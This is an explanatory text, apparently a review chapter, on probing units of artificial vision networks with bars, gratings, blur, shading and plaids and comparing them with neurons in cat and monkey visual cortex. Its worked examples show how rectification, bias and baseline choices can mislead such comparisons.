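An ordinary rectified unit with a negative bias can show a positive interaction without detecting the combination of two bars. Suppose a unit adds two inputs with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1.5, so that it responds only by the amount the sum exceeds 1.5. If each bar provides an input of 1, either bar alone gives a response of 0 and the pair gives 0.5, so the interaction is 0.5. A single bar of double contrast, at either position, also gives 0.5, because the unit responds to the total light at the two positions.

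Ordinary network operations can also produce negative interactions. A rectified unit with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias gives 1 for the first bar, 0 for the second and 0 for the pair, so its interaction is −1. Max-pooling over two units that each respond to a different bar gives 1 for either bar alone and 1 for the pair, so the interaction is again −1, even though max-pooling involves no inhibition.

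For a weighted sum followed by either squaring or rectification, a positive interaction shows that the two weights have the same sign, and a negative one that they have opposite signs. It does not show which of the two operations came after the sum. Changing the polarity of the bars helps, as this comparison of two units with weights of 1 and 1 shows:

| Bar pair | Interaction, squared unit | Interaction, unit with threshold of 1.5 |
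|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 2 | 0.5 |
| One bright, one dark | −2 | 0 |
| Both dark | 2 | 0 |

In a network, the researcher can also read a unit's weighted sum before rectification. For a first-layer unit, the interaction in this sum is exactly zero, so any interaction in the final response must come from rectification. This check is less decisive in deeper layers, where an interaction may remain in the sum because earlier layers have already rectified the unit's inputs, and any of those layers could have produced it.

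The same problem affects real neurons, since an ordinary simple cell can look like a pair detector in the bar-pair test. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, in *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, used bars and gratings and found that simple cells add up light largely linearly. Carandini (2006), in *What simple and complex cells compute*, describes the resulting model as a linear filter followed by a threshold. In one cell the threshold was about 8 spikes per second. Two bars that each contributed 6 to the filter's output would produce no response separately, but together they would make the cell fire at 12 − 8 = 4 spikes per second.

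### Two-bar experiments on complex cells

Movshon and colleagues ran the two-bar test on ten complex cells in cats. They kept one bar, the conditioning bar, in a fixed place and flashed a second bar at the same moment in various positions. All the bars had the cell's preferred orientation. (According to Carandini, turning the display meant putting a hand within centimetres of electrocution, so the researchers did it only once per cell.)

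In the cell the researchers describe most fully, a second bar of the same polarity increased the response only if it was within about 0.3 degrees of visual angle of the conditioning bar. At 0.6 degrees or more it strongly reduced the response, although distant bars sometimes increased it slightly. When the researchers moved the conditioning bar, the pattern moved with it. Two dark bars gave much the same pattern as two bright ones, while pairing a bright bar with a dark one inverted the pattern. The cell had responded almost identically to bright and dark bars shown alone, so the inversion could not be predicted from the single-bar map. An energy unit behaves in all these ways, but a single filter with a threshold does not.

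Their graphs show the response to the pair minus the response to the conditioning bar, so they include the response to the second bar as well as the interaction term. For an energy unit with bars a quarter of a cycle apart, the interaction is 0, but such a graph would show an increase of 1. The reductions they found are therefore stronger evidence than the increases, because a reduction means that adding a bar that excites the cell on its own made the total response smaller.

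Movshon and colleagues then used each cell's responses to gratings to calculate the profile of a linear filter with the same tuning, and compared the bar data with it. The single-bar maps were wider than this profile and lacked its suppressive flanks. On average, the sensitive region of a complex cell was 3.34 times as wide as one stripe of the grating that drove it best, compared with 1.02 times for simple cells. The two-bar profiles matched the calculated profile much better in the four cells they illustrate. They concluded that a complex cell combines the outputs of several subunits, each of which is roughly a linear filter.

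Carandini explains that the conditioning bar drives one of these subunits well above threshold by covering its excitatory stripe, and pushes the subunit with the opposite stripes far below. The remaining subunits hardly respond, so the second bar mostly adds to or subtracts from the response of the active subunit. Carandini also points out that the comparison with gratings allowed a free scaling factor. The evidence is therefore about the shape of the profile, not the size of the response. The scaling factor is needed because the responsiveness of real cells depends on the local contrast, and later models add a step that divides the response according to that contrast.

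An interaction of zero can mislead too, because a unit's responses to two bars can be additive even when an earlier stage is nonlinear. Carandini simulated a simple cell that adds up strongly distorted inputs from many slightly different positions. The distortions average out, so the cell passes the 1978 test of linear summation across space, though it would fail any such test across time.

The order of the bars can matter as well. In five cells, Movshon and colleagues delayed the second bar and found that the first often boosted the response to a neighbouring bar shown after it. In one cell the boost was greatest for a step of about 0.25 degrees in 60 milliseconds, or 4 degrees per second. This was close to the cell's preferred speed for a moving bar, about 3 degrees per second.

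Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, mapped such interactions in much more detail. They divided the screen into 16 adjacent bars and made each one light, dark or grey at random every 16 milliseconds. By correlating the cell's spikes with every pair of bars, they estimated how much the response to each pair differed from the sum of the responses to its two bars. One cell's preference for upward motion was evident in its responses to pairs of bars but not in its responses to single bars. When a bar at position 10 was followed by one just below it, at position 9, the interaction cut the expected response to the later bar by about half.

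The maps also made it possible to choose between two theories of how cells detect motion. In the Reichardt model, which came from research on flies, the cell multiplies signals from neighbouring points after delaying one of them. Results from five direction-selective cells disagreed with every stage of that model and agreed well with the basic energy unit. This is a stronger use of bar pairs than looking for a positive interaction, because each model made a definite prediction for the whole map.

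In a network that processes still images, the two bars of a pair can only be shown simultaneously, but such pairs are quick to test. Sixteen positions give 120 pairs, and four combinations of polarity make 480 images. With 32 single bars and a blank, the full map takes 513 images, each shown only once. The map in cats took 35 minutes of recording for one cell.

### Bars joined into angles

Two bars that meet at a point form an angle, and physiologists have used angles to look for neurons that respond to corners. Ito and Komatsu (2004), in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*, recorded from 114 neurons in V2, the area after V1, in two macaques. Each stimulus consisted of two half-lines that ran from the centre of the neuron's receptive field past its edge, in two of 12 directions. This gave 66 combinations, six of which were straight lines.

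Of the 114 neurons, 91 responded selectively to these stimuli. Of those, 41 responded selectively to angles between 60° and 150°, in a way that was distinct from their responses to straight lines and to sharp angles of 30°. About a quarter of the neurons were highly selective for one particular angle. Ito and Komatsu also tested the half-lines separately and concluded that the neurons were unlikely to be specific angle detectors, because their preferred directions more or less matched one or both arms of their preferred angle, and the best angle produced no larger a response than the best half-line. If the best half-line is one arm of the angle and the other arm also excites the neuron somewhat, the response to the angle is smaller than the sum of the responses to its two arms.

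Boynton and Hegdé (2004), in *Visual Cortex*, showed that a model that only adds the outputs of two V1-like filters can produce much of this pattern. They arranged the angles in a grid, with the direction of one arm changing along the rows and that of the other along the columns. A typical V2 neuron responded along certain rows and columns, that is, whenever one of its preferred arms was present, and so did the model.

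Some V2 neurons responded to an angle but poorly to its arms, which the linear model cannot explain. Boynton and Hegdé inferred that the inputs from V1 interact nonlinearly. In principle, a threshold after the sum would be enough to produce this response, as in the unit that gives 0, 0 and 0.5. Their model neurons, which simply sum their inputs, were also less selective for curved arcs than real V2 neurons are. In *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons*, Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues (2022) have since used a two-layer network with nonlinear steps to model V2 neurons' responses to several superimposed grating patches.

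Ito (2011), in *Underlying neuronal mechanisms to integrate stimulus features embedded within contour stimuli*, reports another route to angle selectivity. In anaesthetised monkeys, V2 neurons that were selective for orientation and end-stopped on one side contributed to the coding of angles. A straight line through such a neuron's receptive field extends into the suppressive zone at one end, whereas a bent line can turn away before reaching it. The neuron may therefore respond more to the bent line, even if the second arm does not excite it.

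Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, ran the angle test on a small artificial network. They trained its two layers one after the other on unlabeled patches of natural photographs, each 14 pixels square. Training pushed each unit to be active only rarely. The 400 units in the first layer became oriented edge filters. Each second-layer unit combined a few of these filters. Some units combined them into longer contours, and others into corners and junctions.

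To test a second-layer unit, Lee and colleagues slid the angles across the patch until they found the position with the strongest response, and took all their measurements there. They excluded units that responded most strongly to random blurry patterns. Among the rest, 17 per cent preferred an angle between 60° and 120°, compared with 22 per cent of the neurons in the V2 data. In an otherwise similar network trained without the pressure for rare activity, the figure was only 2 per cent. Lee and colleagues also counted how many neighbouring angles in the grid produced at least 80 per cent of the peak response, and the network again resembled V2 fairly well.

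The 2 per cent result is the most useful part of the comparison because it shows that a learned two-layer network does not automatically match the neurons. But every statistic in the comparison comes from responses to complete angles, whereas Ito and Komatsu doubted that the neurons were angle detectors because of how the neurons responded to separate half-lines. Each unit in the network also passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that acts as a soft threshold, so a preference for corners needs no special mechanism. Lee and colleagues caution that the match does not mean the cortex works like their network, and suggest that it may instead reflect how common contours, corners and junctions are in natural images.

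### Bars that are too long

End-stopping also depends on how the parts of a stimulus combine. The middle of a long bar excites the neuron, and the ends reduce the response even though they may have no visible effect on their own. Surround suppression is the same phenomenon for a grating that extends beyond the centre of the receptive field. If the surround alone produces only the baseline response, R(2) and R(blank) cancel, and the interaction is the response to centre and surround together minus the response to the centre alone.

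A threshold can also be misleading here. Suppose the centre contributes 6 to a unit's weighted sum and the surround contributes −2. After rectification, the centre alone gives 6, the surround alone gives 0, and the two together give 4. The surround seems to modulate the response without driving the unit, but before rectification the two contributions simply add, since 6 + (−2) = 4. Fixed negative weights are therefore enough to produce a basic form of surround suppression.

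Physiologists have nevertheless often attributed end-stopping and surround suppression to recurrent connections, which link neurons within an area or carry signals back from later areas. Zhang, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction*, looked for both effects in small recurrent networks they had trained to predict how strongly neurons in macaque V1 and V2 respond to natural images. The recurrent layer in these networks updates its responses several times, each time adding input from neighbouring units. The training objective was only to match each recorded neuron's average response, and the training images included no bars or gratings.

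For the length test, the researchers first showed each central unit a black bar 10 pixels long and 2 wide on a white background. They tried 25 positions, five pixels apart, and 16 orientations covering a full circle, only eight of which were different because a bar turned by 180° is the same bar. They then varied the length from 5 to 45 pixels in steps of two, using the position and orientation that had given the largest response on the first update. They kept only the 60 to 80 per cent of units whose response to at least one length stayed at 1.0 or higher throughout.

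In one version of the network, the average response rose with bar length and then fell. The peak corresponded to a receptive field about nine pixels, or 1.2 degrees, across, which is roughly the size expected for V1 neurons in that part of the visual field. Responses to gratings of increasing size also rose and then fell. This version averaged its responses over the updates at two stages. Networks that averaged at only one stage, or at neither, each failed to reproduce end-stopping, surround suppression or the way V1 responses change over time.

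Two controls showed that end-stopping and surround suppression in these networks depended on both the recurrent connections and the training data. The successful networks showed neither effect on the first update, before the recurrent connections had any influence. Networks of the same design also lacked both effects when Zhang and colleagues trained them on responses to small, briefly flashed images, which leave little room for the surround to act. End-stopping has also appeared in PredNet, a recurrent network trained to predict the next frame of a video.

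The match in suppression strength is less persuasive than the controls. Average surround suppression was close to that of real V1 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues set the gratings to 30 per cent contrast partly because this gave the closest match. The length curves are averages over many units, so they do not show what proportion were end-stopped. The receptive fields were about nine pixels wide and were located on a grid with five-pixel steps, so misplaced bars could also have caused errors.

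### Surround suppression in AlexNet and VGG16

Pan and colleagues found surround suppression in AlexNet and VGG16, although neither network has recurrent connections. They trained their own copies on ImageNet. The original AlexNet divides each response by the activity in nearby feature maps, but they replaced this step, so neither network had a built-in mechanism for division.

To find each unit's preferred grating, they tried 6,912 images, combining three sizes, 24 stripe spacings, 12 orientations and eight phases. They left a two-pixel gap on each side between the unit's centre and the surround. They then measured three tuning curves by rotating a grating in the centre alone, rotating one in the surround alone, and rotating the surround grating while keeping the preferred grating in the centre. Their exclusion rules removed about half the units in most layers. They excluded the first three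 layers of VGG16 entirely because the receptive fields there were too small.

In V1, a surround suppresses a neuron most when its stripes have the same orientation as those in the centre. Pan and colleagues found the same on average in most layers of AlexNet and VGG16. They correlated the curve for the centre alone with the curve for the rotating surround. In recordings from V1 the correlation was −0.86, meaning that the orientations that excite a neuron most in the centre suppress it most in the surround. The average correlation was negative in every layer they tested. Suppression was weak in early layers and stronger in later ones, and its strength was closest to V1's in AlexNet's third layer and VGG16's tenth. In untrained networks the surround curve was flat, so the architecture does not produce the effect without training.

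Individual units varied a lot, so the average trend may not hold for a given unit. In some units, the most suppressive orientation did not match the preferred one, and in one unit the surround curve rose and fell with the centre curve instead of opposing it.

A stricter test uses a centre whose orientation the unit does not prefer. In V1, the most suppressive surround follows the orientation of the centre, even when the neuron prefers a different one. Fixed negative weights cannot explain this, because the same surround would then suppress most whatever the centre's orientation. Pan and colleagues rotated the centre by 15°, 30° and 45° from the preferred orientation. On average, the most suppressive surround followed the centre's orientation in VGG16 from the sixth layer onwards, but less clearly in AlexNet.

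They explain this with two layers and a rectification step. For example, two first-layer units, A and B, might each prefer a different pattern. Each unit's preferred pattern adds 1 to that unit's weighted sum when it appears in the centre and subtracts 0.8 when it appears in the surround. A second-layer unit sums their rectified responses, giving A twice the weight of B (the exact ratio does not matter).

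| Pattern in centre | Pattern in surround | Response of A | Response of B | Second-layer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With either pattern A or pattern B in the centre, the surround suppresses most when it has the same pattern. When A appears only in the surround, it pushes unit A below zero, and rectification stops that negative response from reaching the second layer. Without rectification, surround A would suppress most with either pattern in the centre.

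An older explanation is that the surround stimulus spills over into the centre. A surround with the unit's preferred orientation would then excite the unit as well as suppress it, so a non-preferred surround that matches the centre would suppress the unit more overall. Pan and colleagues reply that this does not explain why the effect is more common in later layers.

The study also tested whether the surround subtracts from the response or divides it. A surround that reduces responses of 4 and 8 to 2 and 6 is subtracting 2, while one that reduces them to 2 and 4 is dividing by 2. Division fits V1 neurons better, but subtraction fitted the networks better, especially in early layers, although the fit was imperfect.

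The networks differed from V1 in two other ways. In V1, a patch of grating in the surround suppresses a neuron's response most when it lies beyond the ends of the preferred stripes, where end-stopping also acts. In the networks, the patch's location made little difference, and no single unit showed the V1 pattern. V1 neurons also prefer larger gratings when contrast is low. When Pan and colleagues cut the contrast to 17 per cent of its normal level, only VGG16's eighth layer showed a significant shift towards larger gratings. They suggest that rectification may explain this difference, because it lets a unit's response keep growing with contrast, whereas a neuron's response levels off.

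## Luminance gradients, gratings and blur

At the edge of a bar, brightness jumps within a pixel. Across much of a photograph it changes more gradually, as in the shading on a rounded surface or an out-of-focus background. Bars are a poor test of how a unit responds to gradual changes, because a sharp edge affects many kinds of unit at once.

### A ramp and two filters

The simplest luminance gradient is a ramp, in which brightness rises by the same amount from each pixel to the next. On a ramp with brightness 1, 2, 3, an edge filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 and no bias gives −1 + 0 + 3 = 2. A bar filter with weights of −1, 2 and −1 and no bias gives −1 + 4 − 3 = 0.

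| Pattern | Brightness | Edge filter | Bar filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Steeper ramp | 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Start of a ramp | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sharp edge | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Sharp edge, one pixel to the left | 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Thin bar | 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 4 |

The edge filter measures the slope of the brightness. The bar filter measures how far the middle pixel differs from the average of its neighbours, which reflects a change in slope. A sharp edge affects both filters, but a ramp affects only the edge filter, however steep it is. A ramp therefore separates units sensitive to slope from units sensitive to changes in slope.

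The ramp has to extend past the unit's receptive field, because the bar filter responds where a ramp starts or stops. The researcher should also show the ramp in reverse, to distinguish the edge filter from a unit that adds up the light. A summing unit with weights of 1, 1 and 1 gives 6 for both 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, whereas the edge filter gives 2 for the first and −2 for the second, which rectification turns into 0.

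A weak response to a ramp may only mean that the receptive field is small. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 over 100 pixels, the edge filter gives 0.02 for the ramp and 1 for a sharp edge of the same height. A filter with ten weights of −1 followed by ten of 1 gives 1 for the ramp and 10 for the sharp edge. Both filters measure slope, but the ramp produces 2 per cent of the sharp edge's response in the smaller filter and 10 per cent in the larger one.

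### What a grating measures

Brightness in a sinusoidal grating rises and falls smoothly across the stripes:

brightness at x = L × [1 + C cos(2πfx + φ)]

L is the mean brightness, C the contrast, f the spatial frequency (in cycles per pixel or per degree of visual angle) and φ the phase, which sets where the bright stripes fall. The remaining parameter is orientation. Any image is a sum of such gratings, so a researcher who knows how a linear unit responds to every grating can predict its response to any image.

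Both small filters are tuned to spatial frequency. The table gives each filter's largest response over all phases, for stripes that rise and fall by 1 around the mean.

| Pixels per cycle | Edge filter | Bar filter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

Three adjacent pixels of a broad grating look much like a ramp, so at 16 pixels per cycle the edge filter responds five times as strongly as the bar filter. At two pixels per cycle, the outer two of the three pixels are always equally bright, so the edge filter does not respond.

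A negative bias can make a unit's orientation tuning look sharper at low contrast, although the filter is the same. The unit in the first worked example of bars had weighted sums of 8 for a vertical bar and 2 for an oblique one, and a bias of −1, so it gave 7 and 1. At half the contrast, the sums are 4 and 1, and the unit gives 3 and 0.

Phase tuning is a standard test for distinguishing simple cells from complex cells. As a grating's stripes shift across a linear unit, the unit's response varies as a sine wave. An energy unit, the standard model of a complex cell, responds equally at every phase. Physiologists drift a grating across the receptive field and divide F1, the size of the fluctuation as each stripe passes, by F0, the mean response. By convention, a cell is simple if this ratio is above 1 and complex if below 1. For a network that processes still images, researchers show the grating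 at a series of phases and compute the same ratio.

Rectification and bias can distort this ratio badly. Suppose that a unit's weighted sum swings between −1 and 1 as the phase changes, before adding the bias:

| Bias | Mean response (F0) | Fluctuation (F1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The filter is the same in every row, but a bias of 2 makes the unit look complex. Subtracting the unit's response to a blank image does not help, because it makes the mean zero and the ratio infinite. The test is more reliable for neurons with a low resting rate, which resemble the upper rows.

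Averaging over phases causes a different problem. Before rectification, the average response of a first-layer unit over a full cycle is just its response to a uniform field, whatever the orientation or spatial frequency of the stripes. The tuning curve is then flat even if the unit is sharply tuned. A researcher can avoid this by using the rectified output, or by taking the strongest response over phases instead of the average. (The same precautions apply to gratings shown to digital twins, networks fitted to recordings from an animal's neurons.)

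### Fine stripes and robust networks

Carefully chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can cause image classifiers to make mistakes. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, suspected that such networks rely too much on fine detail. They used gratings to compare standard networks with robust ones, which are trained to be less vulnerable to these changes.

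They made 1,000 Gabor patches (gratings that fade towards the edges) by combining ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases. In each network they chose the layer that best predicted recordings from macaque V1, and tested the central unit for each filter. They averaged each unit's responses over orientation and phase, dropped units with flat curves, and took the peak as the preferred frequency. To imitate a physiology experiment, they drew 150 units at random and compared their preferences with published data for about 100 neurons from the part of V1 that serves central vision. They repeated the draw 1,000 times.

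The score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so a higher score means a closer match. It averaged 0.763 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.817 for a robust one. For the smaller ResNet-18, the scores were 0.771 and 0.790, a difference about half as large as the spread between repeated draws. Both standard and robust networks still had many units that preferred the finest stripes, whereas only 4 of the V1 neurons did.

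Across 40 networks, 14 of them robust, the frequency score correlated with accuracy on disturbed images (0.54) and with how well the network predicted V1 responses (0.66). Kong and colleagues suggest that the visual system may resist small disturbances partly by ignoring very fine detail. The correlations fit that idea, but they do not establish spatial frequency as the cause, because robust training changes much else in a network.

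The absolute match with V1 also depends on an assumed scale. The researchers assumed that each image spans 6.4 degrees of visual angle, so 56 cycles per image equals 8.75 cycles per degree. If they had assumed 12.8 degrees, every unit's preferred frequency in cycles per degree would have halved. The choice of scale matters less when comparing a robust network with its standard counterpart, since both use the same one.

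Averaging over orientation can shift the preferred frequency too. Suppose a unit's response to fine stripes is 10 at one of the ten orientations and 0 at the others, while its response to broad stripes is 2 at every orientation. The averages are 1 for fine stripes and 2 for broad ones, so the method records a preference for broad stripes even though the strongest response was to fine ones. At the coarse end, a grating with 2.5 cycles across a 224-pixel image has about 90 pixels per cycle. A small receptive field covers only a fraction of a stripe, so the grating is effectively a luminance ramp for a unit with such a field.

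### Colour and the choice of baseline

Some neurons respond more than usual to one colour and less than usual to another, a property called colour opponency. In spatial opponency, one grating excites the cell and another inhibits it. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) looked for both in small networks trained to classify images 32 pixels square. The first two layers modelled the retina. The researchers varied the number of filters in the second layer from 1 to 32, because a narrow layer forces the network to compress what it passes on, much as the optic nerve does.

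They showed each network gratings at many orientations, frequencies and phases, and plain fields in 360 hues. A unit counted as opponent if one stimulus in the set raised its response above baseline and another lowered it below baseline. In networks with a narrow second layer, almost all units in that layer were opponent for both colour and space, but most units in the next layer were not.

The baseline was the response to a black image, and this choice determines what the test detects. A unit that simply adds up light never responds less to a grating than to black, because every grating contains some light, so the test correctly classes it as non-opponent. With a mid-grey baseline, the same unit would count as opponent, because a dark stripe on its field produces a smaller response than grey does.

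Rectification can also hide opponency. A unit with a weight of 1 for red, −1 for green and no bias outputs 0 for black, 1 for red and 0 for green, so its response never falls below its baseline for black. With a bias of 0.5, it outputs 0.5, 1.5 and 0, and counts as opponent. Harris and colleagues note that rectification probably set the output of units they classed as unresponsive to 0 for every stimulus. To find the colour that inhibited a unit most, they read its output before rectification.

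As a control, they tested networks with standard random starting weights, found no opponent units, and concluded that training produces opponency. But if all the biases in a rectified network are zero, every unit responds to a black image with 0, so no unit can fall below that baseline, whatever its filter. A better control used random weights with the same mean and variance as trained filters. These networks had some opponent units, but unlike in trained networks, they weren't concentrated in the narrow layer.

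Changes to the training images give stronger evidence that the colour preferences are learned. When Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the red, green and blue channels of each image, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained. When they rotated every hue by 90°, the preferred hues shifted accordingly. The division of labour between layers was less clear in networks trained on the larger photographs of ImageNet, where it appeared only partly and only with the narrowest layers. However, those networks reached only 5 to 20 per cent accuracy and may not have learned enough for a fair test.

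### Blur

Blurring an image weakens its fine detail and turns sharp edges into luminance gradients. Physiologists had found that some V4 neurons respond more to a shape with an intermediate amount of blur than to a sharp one, but they could not show each neuron enough photographs to find out what it was responding to. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) studied this question in AlexNet. They blurred the 362 V4 shapes to seven levels, from no blur to a standard deviation of 32 pixels, which made 2,534 images. They then searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that most excited or suppressed each blur-selective unit.

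In the second layer, 62 per cent of the 256 units gave their largest response to a sharp shape, 28 per cent to an intermediate blur and 10 per cent to the maximum blur. Unit 164, in the last group, shows why the baseline matters here too. It gave negative responses to every shape at every blur level except the highest, where its responses were close to zero because the shapes were nearly blank and no longer suppressed it. The photographs that drew its largest responses showed that it responded most strongly to a boundary between greenish and reddish regions, which no grey shape could contain.

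Entezari and Bair therefore added two criteria. The lax criterion required a unit to respond most at an intermediate blur, with an average response at that level higher than its averages for sharp and for fully blurred shapes. The strict criterion required that average to exceed every response to a sharp or fully blurred shape. In the second layer, 28 units met the lax criterion, and seven of those met the strict one. A larger share of units met the strict criterion in the third and fourth layers, at 11 and 9 per cent.

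Five of the seven strict units preferred regions that were blurry throughout. Unit 77 often preferred a luminance gradient at a particular orientation, such as the shading on the rounded body of a vacuum cleaner. Unit 41 preferred a boundary with a blurry or blank region at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the reverse arrangement suppressed it. Entezari and Bair call unit 41 a blur-contrast boundary unit. Such units could help find the outline of a sharply focused bird against a soft background, a common composition in the photographs AlexNet learned from.

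The test with blurred shapes missed most of these boundary units. Entezari and Bair inspected the patches that most excited each of the 256 units in the second layer, and judged 36 units to be mainly selective for blur-contrast boundaries and 16 more to be partly so. The strict criterion had found only one boundary unit, unit 41, and the lax one had found several others. A test that blurs the whole image can miss such units because blur may raise the response in one part of the receptive field and lower it in another. For example, suppose a unit's output is the amount of fine detail on the right minus the amount on the left. Its output is 0 for a texture that is sharp everywhere or blurred everywhere, and it responds only when the two sides differ. Any blur appeared to suppress some of the units the test missed.

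The count of 36 is based on visual judgement, and blur is hard to tell apart from other properties. A blank wall and an out-of-focus one both lack fine detail, and the patches that most strongly activated unit 41 also tended to go from light to dark across the boundary. Artificial images with one blurred half and one sharp half, matched for brightness, would separate blur from these other properties. Entezari and Bair recommend developing stimuli with blur-defined boundaries for this purpose. They predict that similar neurons exist in visual cortex, perhaps in V4, and that physiologists using uniformly blurred shapes would overlook many of them.

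### Flat and shaded shapes

Shading is one of the main cues to solid shape, and a luminance gradient can make a flat disc look like a ball. Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, tested whether V4 neurons respond to solid shape. Physiologists had studied V4 mainly with flat patterns for decades. The team started with random computer-drawn solid shapes, then made altered copies of the ones that drove a neuron well and used these in the next round. They also showed the best shapes as flat silhouettes.

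Their index of solid preference is

SP = (S − F) / max(S, F)

where S is the neuron's total response to the solid versions and F its total response to the flat ones. A score of 1 means that the neuron responded only to solid shapes, and −1 that it responded only to flat ones. Of 143 neurons, 94 scored above zero.

A unit can prefer shaded images without preferring solid shape. The interior of a flat silhouette has uniform brightness, so the three-pixel edge filter gives 0 there. Shading turns the interior into something like a brightness ramp, and the filter responds to it. If the researcher tested only the interior of the shape, this filter would score 1, although it only measures the difference between two pixels.

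Srinath and colleagues addressed this with controls on V4 neurons. When they varied the contrast of the shapes, 11 neurons that preferred solid shapes still had an average score of 0.26, down from 0.46 in the original test. They also used random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns in which a shape is visible only through differences between the two eyes' images. With these, 11 solid-preferring neurons averaged 0.21, down from 0.37. Some drop is expected because the researchers had picked neurons with clear preferences. The stereogram result is more important because stereograms contain no shading.

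Srinath and colleagues then ran the evolving-shape experiment on the third layer of AlexNet, with 20 rounds for each unit. Among the 376 units that responded to enough shapes, the average score was 0.15, and the spread of scores was similar to that in V4. Because AlexNet was not trained to judge depth, they suggest that extracting solid shape early may be a generally useful strategy for recognising objects.

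The match is weaker evidence for AlexNet than for V4 because it relies on shading and highlights. AlexNet receives a single image, so it cannot take the stereogram test, and a unit tuned to luminance gradients could produce the same score. A negative bias can inflate the index too, just as it sharpens orientation tuning. With a bias of −7, weighted sums of 10 for a solid shape and 8 for a flat one give a score of 0.67 instead of 0.2. (A network trained to work out curvature from shading poses the converse puzzle, because its units look like detectors of bars and edges.)

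In a conference abstract, *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) traced the inputs of third-layer units in AlexNet back through the second layer to the first. From this, they predicted that V4 neurons for solid shape receive almost all their drive from filters for broad, colourless patterns, while those for flat shape depend more on colour contrast. They have begun testing this in V4. Shading consists of broad, colourless patterns, so the prediction fits both interpretations. Such filters could be the first step towards extracting solid shape, or they could fully explain the preference by themselves.

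### Plaids

Adding two gratings with different orientations makes a plaid. As with a pair of bars, the researcher asks whether the response to the combination can be predicted from the responses to its parts. Most plaid experiments use moving gratings. If one grating drifts at 60° and the other at −60°, the plaid appears to drift at 0°. Smith, Majaj and Movshon (2005) describe how neurons in V1 signal only the directions of the component gratings, while some neurons in MT, a motion area, respond to the direction of the whole pattern.

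Physiologists call these component cells and pattern cells. A component cell that prefers gratings drifting at 0° responds to a plaid when either of its gratings drifts in that direction, which happens when the plaid drifts at 60° or −60°. Its tuning curve for plaids therefore has two peaks. A pattern cell's curve has one peak, at the same direction for plaids as for gratings.

A broadly tuned filter can produce a single peak without combining motion signals in any special way. Suppose the effects of the two gratings simply add:

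| Response to a single grating | Narrowly tuned unit | Broadly tuned unit |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction | 10 | 10 |
| 60° away | 0.5 | 7 |
| 120° away | 0 | 2 |
| **Response to a plaid** | | |
| Preferred direction | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| 60° away | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

The broadly tuned unit responds most when the plaid drifts in its preferred direction, so it can be mistaken for a pattern cell. This mistake is a real risk in rodents, whose visual neurons tend to have short, wide receptive fields and broad tuning.

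Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2023), in *Truly pattern*, looked for pattern cells in three visual areas of the rat: V1 and two neighbours, LM and RL. Among neurons with a clear preferred direction, pattern cells made up 6 per cent in V1 and 9 per cent in LM, and RL had only one. Component cells made up 16 to 27 per cent, and the rest fitted neither description. *Pattern and Component Motion Responses in Mouse Visual Cortical Areas* describes pattern cells as sparse in primate V1 but much more common in higher areas.

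The researchers estimated each neuron's linear filter by showing it random noise and averaging the frames that came just before it fired. They then calculated how that filter, followed by a simple nonlinear step, would respond to gratings and plaids. If a broad filter caused pattern tuning, the calculated responses should show it too. Based on these responses, most of the 58 component cells were still classified as component cells, but none of the 17 pattern cells were still classified as pattern cells, and many were classified as component cells instead. The noise method gave fainter filters for pattern cells, so poor estimates could explain some of the failures, but they alone would not explain why the calculated curves so often had the two peaks of a component cell.

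Matteucci and colleagues ran the same tests on DorsalNet, a six-layer network that learned to work out a virtual agent's movement from what the agent sees. It takes in video, so its units can have a preferred direction of motion. The share of component units fell sharply from the first layer to the last, and the share of pattern units rose. Linear filters again predicted the responses of component units much better than those of pattern units.

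Matteucci and colleagues also used DorsalNet to test whether pattern tuning goes together with phase tolerance, since both need a nonlinear combination of inputs. They used an index related to the F1/F0 ratio, which measures how many standard deviations the response power at the grating's temporal frequency is above the average power. Values above 3 indicate a simple cell. In the rat, the median was 2.31 for pattern cells and 2.71 for component cells, a difference that barely reached significance. In DorsalNet, the medians were 2.86 and 2.99, which did not differ significantly. The index fell from just above 3 in the first two layers to between 2 and 2.8 in later ones, for both component and pattern units. Phase tolerance and pattern tuning both increased with depth, but a unit could have either one without the other.

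## What counts as a match with a neuron

Researchers who call a unit "V4-like", or compare it to a complex cell, usually want to conclude something about what the unit does. That argument has four premises:

1. The probe measured the unit's tuning correctly.
2. The unit's tuning matches the neuron's.
3. The match is specific, meaning that an arbitrary network would not have produced it.
4. Units and neurons with similar tuning have similar functions.

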